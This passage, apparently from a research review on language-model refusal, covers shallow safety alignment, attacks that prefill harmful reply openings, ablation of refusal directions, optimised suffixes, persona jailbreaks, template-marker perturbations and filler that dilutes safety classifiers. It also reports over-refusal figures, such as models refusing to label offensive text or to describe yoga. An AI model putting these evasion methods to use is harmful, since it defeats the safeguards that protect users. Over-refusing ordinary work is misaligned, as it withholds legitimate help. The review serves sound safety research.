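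Researchers disagree about whether complying or refusing is the error when the user supplies the harmful text. Chu and colleagues count a translation of a hateful passage as a failure. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, count a refusal to translate a question about making a poisonous gas as over-refusal, because the user has asked for a translation and not for the method. But they consider some tasks on quoted text harmful in their own right, such as rewriting a call to bomb civilians to make it more persuasive.

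This seems the better approach, and it is close to OpenAI's reasoning for its exception on transformed text. A translated question gives no instructions for making the gas, but a more persuasive call to violence is more dangerous than the original. Translating detailed instructions is a harder case because it could make them available to new readers.

Labelling text as offensive is an easier case, because the label adds nothing dangerous and moderators need it. Yet *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports refusal rates on this task of 54.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and 39.7 percent for Gemma 2 9B when the prompts did not insist on an answer.

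### Resisting dilution without refusing legitimate prompts

The maximum rule resists dilution, but a model that followed it would refuse to summarise ten customer complaints if one contained a death threat. With the scores and threshold from the earlier example (0.9 for the threat, 0 for the other complaints and a threshold of 0.2), the average is 0.09, so a model that followed the average rule would correctly comply.

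If the threat is replaced with a harmful request from the user that also scores 0.9, the scores stay the same, so the maximum rule correctly refuses and the average rule wrongly complies. Each rule gets only one of the two prompts right, and changing the threshold can't help because the prompts have identical scores. To get both right, a model has to distinguish a user asking for harm from one showing an example of it, which the scores don't capture. Partial compliance would help with the second prompt, but the model would still have to make that distinction first.

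Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on legitimate ones, measures how well a model separates the two. For the pair above, J is zero under both rules, although the model refuses everything under one and nothing under the other. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. *RefusalBench* also reports that Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and that the model was no better at detecting requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses.

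The results Jordan collected also suggest that a model can refuse most harmful requests without much over-refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8 percent of the StrongREJECT requests and 32.8 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, a J of 0.65. Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9 and 7.0 percent, a J of 0.88. But few of these prompts mix a legitimate task with quoted harmful text, so a high J does not show that a model would handle the complaints correctly.

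A test set's vocabulary can also inflate J. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that common safety datasets rely too heavily on alarming words, and that models previously rated reasonably safe became unsafe when requests kept their harmful intent without those words. A model that reacts mainly to vocabulary could therefore score well on a test whose harmful requests are full of alarming words and whose harmless requests contain few. Adding harmless requests with the same alarming words would show whether the model is reacting to vocabulary.

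## Measurements of the first words of the response

The experiments described so far change the prompt and record whether the model refuses. Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and measures where in the reply the effects of safety training appear. Qi and colleagues took this approach in the 2024 paper that introduced the term "shallow safety alignment".

### The difference between two models at each token

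At any point in a text, one can calculate how far apart a chat model and its base model are in their predictions of the next token. Qi and colleagues used the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the divergence at token *k* is

Dₖ = Σ P_aligned(*v*) × ln[P_aligned(*v*) / P_base(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditioned on the prompt and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the reply. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it is large if the chat model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

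Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one beginning a refusal and the other an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005.

A chat model's own replies to harmful instructions are nearly all refusals, which reveal little about how it would continue a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues therefore used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of their 330 instructions, and ran both the base and chat versions of each model over these fixed texts. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After the first few tokens, the chat version predicted the rest of the harmful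 answer much as the base version did.

The divergence also includes changes from training chat models to be helpful and to write in a certain style. Part of the early peak may come from the way a chat model opens any reply, and the same measurement on harmless instructions would show how much. The low values at later positions are harder to explain this way, because they limit the combined effect of all the training at those positions.

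### Starting the reply for the model

The divergence shows where the two models differ, but not whether the difference in the opening is enough to make a model safe. To test that, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their replies with a refusal phrase and continue from there. The table gives the percentage of the 330 instructions that led to harmful output.

| Start of the reply | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
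|---|---|---|
| No phrase supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These base models had no safety training, yet the longest phrase made them almost as safe as the chat versions. This is probably because they have learned from ordinary writing that an apology of this kind seldom precedes a set of instructions. The chat models open with the same kind of phrase. Llama-2-7B's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of the instructions, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" for 96.7 percent. Safety training could therefore produce nearly all of the observed improvement by making a few opening words more likely.

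In the reverse test, Qi and colleagues supplied chat models with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue. The chat version of Llama-2-7B produced no harmful output when it wrote its own opening, but the rate rose to 42.1 percent after five supplied tokens, 51.5 percent after ten and 57.0 percent after forty. The first five tokens accounted for most of the increase. Any protection that remained deeper in the reply was probably small, because even the base model, which had no safety training, produced harmful output in only 68.6 percent of cases.

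### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the examples and rewards used in training. People who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning normally decline at once, rather than writing half of a harmful answer and then refusing to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would come next.

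The probability of a complete harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the second is still one. The model would then look perfectly safe to a developer who tests only whole replies.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* adds that common training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which favours changing a few influential tokens over changing many. The same opening earns a reward for any harmful request, so training does not require the model to learn a different opening for each. In the paper's test of Llama-2-7B's chat version on 50 varied harmful requests, every refusal began with "I", and 96 percent began with "I cannot fulfill".

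The team turned this regularity into a defence. It collects the first tokens of a model's refusals, forces every reply to start with one of them, and lets the model write the rest. Across four models and eight kinds of jailbreak, this reduced harmful output substantially while leaving answers to benign requests usable. That second result matters for the question about prompts. The forced token is drawn in the same way for harmless and harmful requests, so if it alone decided what followed, the model would treat both alike. It can go on to help with one and refuse the other only because later tokens still draw on the prompt. (A bare "I" makes this easy, since it can begin an offer of help as well as a refusal.)

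### Training a model to recover

To deepen the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", which contain a harmful instruction, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the training cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, and to keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to them.

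After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. The next table gives the percentage of harmful instructions that led to harmful output.

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
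| Automatically optimised suffix on the prompt | 36.5 | 18.4 |

In a standard comparison of answer quality, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, because the supplied openings were no longer than those in the training examples. The last two rows are better evidence that depth itself helps, because nothing in the training resembled those conditions, but the improvement against optimised suffixes was the smallest.

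A second experiment protected the opening of the response during fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B's chat version to summarise conversations raised its harmful output from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later predictions much less. Harmful output then rose only to 3.2 percent, and the summaries were nearly as good. This model's safety therefore appears to depend on the first few tokens of its response.

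### Response depth and prompt coverage

These measurements don't establish which part of the prompt a refusal depends on. Response depth is how far into the reply safety training changes what the model writes, while prompt coverage is how much of the prompt can affect whether the model refuses. A model could have any combination of the two, as four hypothetical models illustrate. B+H is again a prompt with harmless filler before the harmful request.

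| What the model reacts to | Where training changes the reply | B+H, model writes its own opening | H alone, reply already begun harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | Opening only | refuse | comply |
| Leading content only | Opening only | comply | comply |
| Whole prompt | Throughout | refuse | refuse |
| Leading content only | Throughout | comply | refuse |

The tests by Qi and colleagues correspond to the last column, where the first two models behave identically. Each of the 330 instructions stood alone, so the harmful request was both the leading content and the entire message. A concatenation test corresponds to the third column, which can't distinguish the first model from the third. An experimenter needs both tests to place a real model in the table.

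The first combination is possible because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and there is some evidence that real models show it. Qi and colleagues found shallow alignment in the Llama 2 family. In the translation experiments by Chu and colleagues, Llama 2 refused more often when the hateful passage came last than when it was in the middle. A model that reacted only to leading content would have translated both texts, since both began with harmless news.

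If most of the protection lies in the first words of the response, any text added to the prompt that changes those words can change everything after them. Suppose Llama-2-7B's chat version opens with a refusal with probability *r* and that every other opening is as damaging as ten supplied harmful tokens. Its rate of harmful output would then be about (1 − *r*) × 51.5 percent. If filler lowered *r* from 0.99 to 0.60, harmful output would rise from 0.5 to about 21 percent, only because the filler made a different first phrase more likely. The estimate is probably too high, since many openings that aren't refusals are less damaging than the start of a harmful answer. The same mechanism may also lead the model to refuse a harmless question, if an alarming word makes it more likely to open with an apology.

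This gives another explanation for order effects. Suppose the filler comes with a harmless task, such as summarizing the paragraph about bridges, and the model handles the tasks in order. For H+B, it has to decline at the start of the reply, where refusals appear in its training examples. For B+H, it writes the summary first and has to decline partway through, where the training examples contain few or no refusals. A shallow model might then refuse less often for B+H even if it detected the harmful request equally well in both cases. This would look like dependence on the prompt's leading content, although it would be caused by the refusal's position in the response.

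An experimenter can test whether the opening of the response affects refusal by telling the model which task to answer first and varying that separately from the order in the prompt. If refusals follow the order of the reply, the response opening is responsible. Filler that contains no task also helps, because it leaves the model no other task to answer first. The size of the effect is unclear, because Qi and colleagues supplied openings taken from harmful answers, and a harmless summary may weaken a later refusal much less.

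### Refusing further into a reply

The recovery training by Qi and colleagues covered harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a paper from October 2025, tested much longer ones. The researchers produced harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, gave a model the first part of each, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

Newer models had much the same weakness as Llama 2. On one set of harmful requests, 25 supplied tokens cut refusals from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent, even on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. Recovery training increased the number of supplied tokens needed to suppress refusals but did not remove the weakness. After 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 model refused at most 1.3 percent of requests on any of four test sets, while a version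 with recovery training refused between 47 and 61 percent. Just fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced the recovery-trained model's refusals at 100 tokens from 90 to 10 percent.

Counting refusal phrases is an imperfect measure because it treats a model as failing to refuse if it drifts into harmless generalities or refuses only after 60 tokens. Still, the scoring method is unlikely to explain such large differences.

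The remedy in *Any-Depth Alignment* needs no training. At intervals during a reply, the software copies the conversation, inserts the template markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. With this check, the ordinary Gemma 2 model refused 79 to 94 percent of the requests after 500 harmful tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent. A variant that checks the model's internal state at the inserted markers, instead of the text it generates after them, did better.

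Over-refusal appears low. The check flagged 6.2 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, and Gemma 2 refused 14.0 percent on its own. These figures are hard to compare because the first counts only the prompts that the check flagged, and the check can't undo a refusal that the model would have written anyway.

The inserted markers in effect give the model a second response opening, and it starts refusing again there. So the model still had the information it needed to refuse, even hundreds of tokens after the end of the prompt, but lacked a position at which training had made a refusal likely. This fits a model with broad coverage and shallow depth, but doesn't prove broad coverage. The markers can attend to the harmful text in the reply as well as to the original request, and either could cause the refusal. One could separate the two by following a harmful request with 500 tokens of harmless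 text and then inserting the markers. If the model still refused, the request would have to be the cause.

### A written decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) starts from the premise that a short early span steers the rest of a response, and it trains the model to make an explicit decision there. The model first writes a line assessing what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision in the final turn matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful. The method targets conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, so that the last message may look innocent.

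The paper reports that this training changes the model over the whole assessment, with a peak near the decision, instead of only in the first few tokens. It compares the model before and after the training, with both versions instructed to assess and decide. However, the measurement is indirect, because the researchers ran both versions over replies that the original model wrote without that instruction, and those replies contain neither an assessment nor a decision. The peak falls where a decision would usually appear in the trained model's own output. Measuring the divergence on that output would be more convincing.

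The paper's interventions are stronger evidence. On the final turns of 104 test conversations, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones. The decision therefore influences the reply, but training also changed how the models reply after the decision.

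The researchers then forced the models to decide to refuse, but supplied the start of a harmful reply anyway. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama 3.1 model resisted short openings and weakened gradually as they got longer, while training only slightly increased the length of opening that Qwen3-8B could resist. The safety-relevant text is now longer and easier to inspect, but the protection still fades once someone else writes enough of the reply.

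The method raised the average rate of safe replies in multi-turn tests from 59.9 to 90.4 percent on Llama 3.1 and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent on Qwen3-8B. It also raised the rate of refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 10.0 to 20.4 percent on Llama 3.1 and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent on Qwen3-8B. The paper describes this as somewhat higher over-refusal, which understates the increase.

A written assessment would also be useful in a concatenation test, because it may show whether a model that omits the harmful request from its reply had noticed the request. If the assessment of a B+H prompt describes only the bridges, the failure is probably in coverage rather than depth.

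### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before the reply that the user sees. This could make refusal depend less on the reply's first few words, because the model can reason about the request first.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each, and sampled five replies from each chain. If the prompt alone determined refusal, replies from different chains would vary no more than replies from the same chain. On all four models, fixing the chain made the replies considerably more consistent. For gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

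The researchers then looked for when the outcome was settled, using 32 prompts where different chains of reasoning had led to different results. On a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning was often enough to settle it. For one prompt, two opening sentences that framed the same request slightly differently gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 runs each. On gpt-oss-20b, whose developers trained it to reason about safety policy, the outcome was settled more gradually. The researchers chose these prompts because the reasoning affected the outcome, so the results can't show how often it does.

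Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) suggest in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning seldom changes whether a model refuses. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning whether it would eventually refuse. On four open models, the classifier scored a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance 84 to 95 percent of the time. A similar classifier that saw only the token did little better than chance. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

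Ri and colleagues also cut each chain of thought short, sampled eight replies from what remained, and found that the replies mostly agreed even when only the first fifth of the reasoning was left. They conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in a direction the model has already taken. But if the model would refuse a prompt every time, its replies would agree perfectly with or without reasoning. To show that the first fifth determines the outcome, one would have to compare agreement after the first fifth with agreement before any reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues made that kind of comparison for complete chains and found a real difference.

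The two papers are compatible if the outcome is predictable from the start for most prompts and the reasoning matters for the rest. In both papers, any influence the reasoning has seems to come mostly early, except perhaps on gpt-oss-20b. This is a weaker form of shallowness than the original one, since a fifth of a long chain of thought can be hundreds of tokens.

Ri and colleagues also applied their classifier at 20 points along the prompt. Its predictions were poor over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. We would expect this pattern from a model that gathers information from every part of the prompt and combines it just before replying, because its internal state at an early point can't reflect text it has not yet processed. The late improvement is therefore not evidence that only the end of a prompt matters.

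In a reasoning model, a refusal can also fail at a second boundary, where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that several reasoning models with partial safety training show internal signs of an upcoming refusal while they reason, but that these signs drop abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Such a model could detect throughout its reasoning that a request is harmful and still begin its answer by complying.

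### Who may start the reply

A test can supply the first words of a model's reply only if the model's developer allows it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique to developers for skipping preambles, producing a format such as JSON or keeping Claude in character. By October 2025, it was available only with extended thinking off. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support it at all, according to Anthropic's release notes, which give no reason for the change.

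Later models go further in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer turn off the thinking that comes before a reply in that model or in Claude Fable 5.1. By default, the software returns the thinking blocks without their text.

Closing this route protects users however deep the model's training is, but it doesn't make the training deeper. A user's message can still influence how the model begins, and developers can still write earlier assistant turns, as Yang and colleagues did when they gave Opus 4.6 invented refusals and acceptances. For outside researchers, the change removes the most direct test of response depth, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models and older Claude models such as Sonnet 4. On Opus 5.5, the visible answer may come after long hidden reasoning, in which case an experimenter who measures only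 the answer's first words isn't measuring the response opening that Qi and colleagues studied.

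## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can check whether it detected that a request was harmful, even if it answered the request. They look at its activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template markers that follow the instruction. For each layer and marker, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The model's refusal direction is the difference that best controlled refusal on another set of instructions.

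Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length one is (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activation (5, 0) has a refusal signal of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Removing the direction means subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (1.8, −2.4) and a signal of zero. Adding the direction means adding (4, 3), which moves the average harmless prompt to the harmful average.

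A difference between averages shows only a correlation. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so the difference also reflects their subject and style. To test whether the direction causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed the models' activations. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

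The direction may represent more than a tendency to refuse, since in that reply the model also described a harmless subject as dangerous. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

A single direction also doesn't fully account for refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B's chat version gave harmful output for 79.9 percent of 159 requests without a system message, but for only 22.6 percent with its default one. Qwen 7B's rates were similar with and without a system message. Text at the front of the prompt could therefore still reduce Llama 2's harmful output without relying on this direction. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites later work that found several independent refusal directions.

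### Random and optimised suffixes

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study text added to the end of a prompt. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat refused, each one alone, with a random suffix, and with a suffix of the same length that an automatic search had optimised to defeat refusal. At the last token of the prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example above, the activation (5, 0) has length 5 and a signal of 4, so its cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8.

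The similarity was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The harmful text had the same position and the same share of the prompt in both suffix conditions, so the particular tokens in the suffix must have mattered. Without the random suffix, a researcher could not have distinguished this from the effect of adding any text.

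Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the optimised suffix was added, they shifted their attention to the suffix. This resembles dilution because the request receives less weight, but a few well-chosen tokens have an effect that might otherwise require a lot of filler.

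Arditi and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only one model and one optimised suffix. The random suffix did not weaken the refusal signal, but it was short, and 5,000 tokens of filler might have a different effect.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) repeated the last-token measurement and found that jailbreak prompts markedly lower the similarity. It concludes that jailbreaks "directly alter the model's internal safety-related activations". This has to be true in a weak sense, because a prompt can only change a model's response by changing its activations. It would be more informative to know whether the model has stopped representing the request as harmful or has only stopped preparing to refuse.

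### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate in a well-behaved model, because it refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the harmful instructions a model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last template token after it. Both tokens can draw on the whole instruction.

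At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model refused. Harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to other harmful instructions, and harmless ones that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last template marker, the activations grouped by the model's behaviour instead, and accepted harmful instructions were closer to accepted harmless ones.

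Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction by the same subtraction Arditi and colleagues had used for refusal, but at the last token of the instruction. On Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a model's activations, which is called steering, made the model refuse harmless instructions, so a refusal could not show how the two directions' effects differed.

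The team designed a "reply inversion" test to separate them. The prompt gives an instruction, such as one to make a cake, then asks whether the instruction could cause harm and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model should then respond to a harmful instruction with a word of acceptance and to a harmless one with a word of refusal. The table lists the typical answers Zhao and colleagues describe.

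| Instruction | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the instruction, while the refusal direction makes it output a refusal without changing that judgement.

One objection is that the experiment counts "No" as a refusal, although a model that replies "No" has answered the question. Refusing ordinarily means declining to answer. If adding the refusal direction makes the model answer instead, that seems to undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction narrowly, as a trigger for tokens that have the meaning of refusal. The test fits that description but does not show that the direction represents a decision to decline. Because the prompt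 allowed only two answers, a fairer test would let the model reply freely and count how often it declines.

The result for harmless instructions in the last column has another weakness as evidence. If the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely, the model will say "No" about the cake whether or not its judgement has changed. The harmfulness direction gives better evidence, because adding it changed "No" to "Certainly", the opposite of what a push towards words of refusal would do. This is a good reason to think that the two directions are different.

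### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some kinds of jailbreak. A check based on the harmfulness signal flagged 75 percent of the persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

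Later measurements show that this does not hold for every jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewording the request did the reverse, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The patterns were similar on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Of the three, the persona is closest to concatenation because it mainly adds text around a request, so its result is the most relevant to mixed prompts. The other two change the request itself, so a low harmfulness signal may only mean that the new wording no longer looked harmful. The persona result shows that added text can weaken a refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. Other failures on mixed prompts may have different causes. In a very long prompt, for example, the model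 may fail to detect the request.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* likewise found that, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, internal signs of harm stayed almost perfectly accurate while an attack removed most refusals.

For reworded requests, the refusal signal was active at the end of the prompt, but the model complied anyway. A strong refusal signal before the reply evidently does not guarantee a refusal, which fits poorly with the idea that one direction controls refusal. Chua and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their result for reworded requests is an exception.

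Chua and colleagues used their findings to train models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would be active together, both in the prompt and in the reply. Averaged over four jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell to a little over a fifth of its original level on both models, and over-refusal did not increase. This fits the idea that, before this training, one signal could be active without the other. But the training also rewarded written refusals of harmful prompts, which may explain some of the improvement.

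Researchers applying these measurements to a concatenation test would have to choose the token carefully. In H+B, the filler cannot affect the request's own tokens, so an intact harmfulness signal at the end of the request is not evidence about the filler's effect. The last token of the user's message belongs to the filler, so a low signal there might reflect only the filler. In B+H, an intact harmfulness signal at the last token of the request would show that the filler had not hidden the harm, and measuring at the template markers would show whether the refusal signal had also survived.

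### Dependence on the template markers

If the refusal signal forms at the template markers, changing or removing them should affect refusals. Zhao and colleagues report that removing the marker after a prompt may stop a model from refusing it. An earlier paper, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), tested the ordinary chat version of Llama-2-7B with its chat markers and with a plain text template. On 400 direct harmful requests, 2.75 percent of responses received the highest harm score with the markers and 11.75 percent without them. On another set of 520 requests, the figure was 0.19 percent, or one response, in both cases. The markers therefore made this model safer on some requests, but most of its safety did not depend on them.

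Small changes to the template had larger effects on some other models. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that adding one character to the end of the template made most of eight small open models answer harmful requests far more often, but hardly affected Llama 2 or Llama 3. The added character comes immediately before the reply and also changed which first words the affected models were likely to write, so it may have worked by changing the opening of the response without affecting how the models represented the request.

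Leong and colleagues tested their hypothesis about the closing markers on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families, none larger than 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful and harmless instructions of equal length and measured which parts of the prompt its last token attended to. With harmful instructions, many heads shifted attention from the instruction to the template markers. In one head of Llama-3-8B, the last token attended to "tea" when the user asked about green tea, but to the marker "assistant" when the user asked for help evading plagiarism software.

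Attention weights alone don't show that a model uses the information it attends to, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing that information. While the model processed the last token of a harmful prompt, they replaced the values available to it from one region, either the instruction or the template markers, with the corresponding values from a harmless prompt. A probe then estimated how likely the model was to comply. Replacing the values at the template markers raised the estimate substantially, even when the researchers replaced them in only a few important attention heads. Replacing the values at the instruction usually had much less effect.

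When the last token attends to the markers, they already contain information about the harmful instruction, and that copy remains when the researchers replace the values at the instruction. The swap therefore shows where the last token gets its information, but not which part of the user's text that information came from. This means the experiment doesn't test the rule that refusal follows the last part of the prompt.

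The eight heads that Arditi and colleagues studied attended mainly to the instruction, which seems to conflict with these results. The discrepancy may arise partly because Leong and colleagues measured how attention shifted between harmful and harmless prompts, and a head can shift towards the template while still attending mainly to the instruction. The two teams also studied different models.

Leong and colleagues next kept the harmless values at the template markers while the models wrote replies to harmful requests. The models complied about as often as they did under established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. But the harmless values also carry information about a different request, so the swap may have confused the models about what the user wanted. Swapping values between two harmless requests would test for this. If the model often answered the wrong request, the swap would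 affect more than safety.

On Llama-3-8B, successful jailbreaks also reduced what Leong and colleagues call harmfulness features at all the template markers. They interpret this as a loss of information about harm. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks may instead have reduced only the refusal signal, while the last token of the instruction still represented the request as harmful. Leong and colleagues found these features by subtracting average activations at the template markers, where activations tend to group by the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in essentially the same way.

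The team does not claim that every safety-trained model relies this heavily on its template. They suggest that the reliance may depend on a model's size, and that some training methods may prevent it, perhaps by accident.

### Long prompts and larger models

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that the refusal signal in an open reasoning model weakened as the benign reasoning before its answer grew longer.

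We would expect the measured signal to fall if long text dilutes a refusal, but it could also fall for other reasons. Researchers usually calculate the refusal direction from short, single requests. In a prompt of many thousands of tokens, the model may represent a coming refusal somewhat differently, so the original direction would miss part of it. To check, a researcher could recalculate the direction from long harmful and long harmless prompts, then test whether removing it still prevents refusals at that length.

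Cosine similarity can fall even when the refusal signal stays the same, because it depends on the length of the whole activation. Suppose a long document gives the activation in the earlier example a third component, unrelated to refusal, so that (5, 0) becomes (5, 0, 12). The refusal signal is still 4, but the activation's length grows from 5 to 13, and the cosine similarity drops from 0.80 to 0.31. A graph of cosine similarity would make refusal appear to fade. The drop might still matter, since models rescale their activations between layers, so researchers should report both the refusal signal and the cosine similarity.

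Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues included models of up to 72 billion, and Chua and colleagues extended part of their work to models of 70 and 72 billion, but the detailed studies of suffixes and template markers used much smaller models. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of commercial models such as Claude, so they can't check whether harmfulness and refusal separate in the same way in those models. In models that reason before answering, measuring at the end of the prompt would also miss any change of decision during the reasoning.

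## Tests of separate safety classifiers

A developer can run a safety classifier alongside a chat model, as well as training the chat model to refuse. The classifier is a separate model, or a small probe on the chat model's activations, that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe. Some of the apparent refusals in earlier experiments came from such filters. A classifier is easier to test for dilution than a chat model because it only produces a label. It doesn't translate, summarise or call tools, so it can't skip a harmful passage or fail at a long task, and a "safe" label on a harmful text means it missed the harm.

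### Filler compared with repetition

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effects of dilution and length with two test sets. In Benign-Fill, they surrounded a harmful or harmless text with neutral Wikipedia passages. In Needle-Repeat, they repeated a harmful text until it reached the same length, which kept the harmful share at 100 percent. They used eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, with 1,100 harmful texts at each length. The texts came from 17 existing benchmarks and included prompts and model responses.

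Unsafe recall is the percentage of harmful texts that a classifier labels unsafe. With filler, average unsafe recall fell from 76.04 percent at 256 words to 25.10 percent at 32,768. With repetition, it fell only from 85.41 to 67.50 percent.

Chen and colleagues count 15 classifiers, but two models are counted twice, once with a strict setting and once with a loose one. The 76.04 and 25.10 are averages over the 13 distinct models. The table shows six of these models, with all figures in percent.

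| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless texts labelled safe, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
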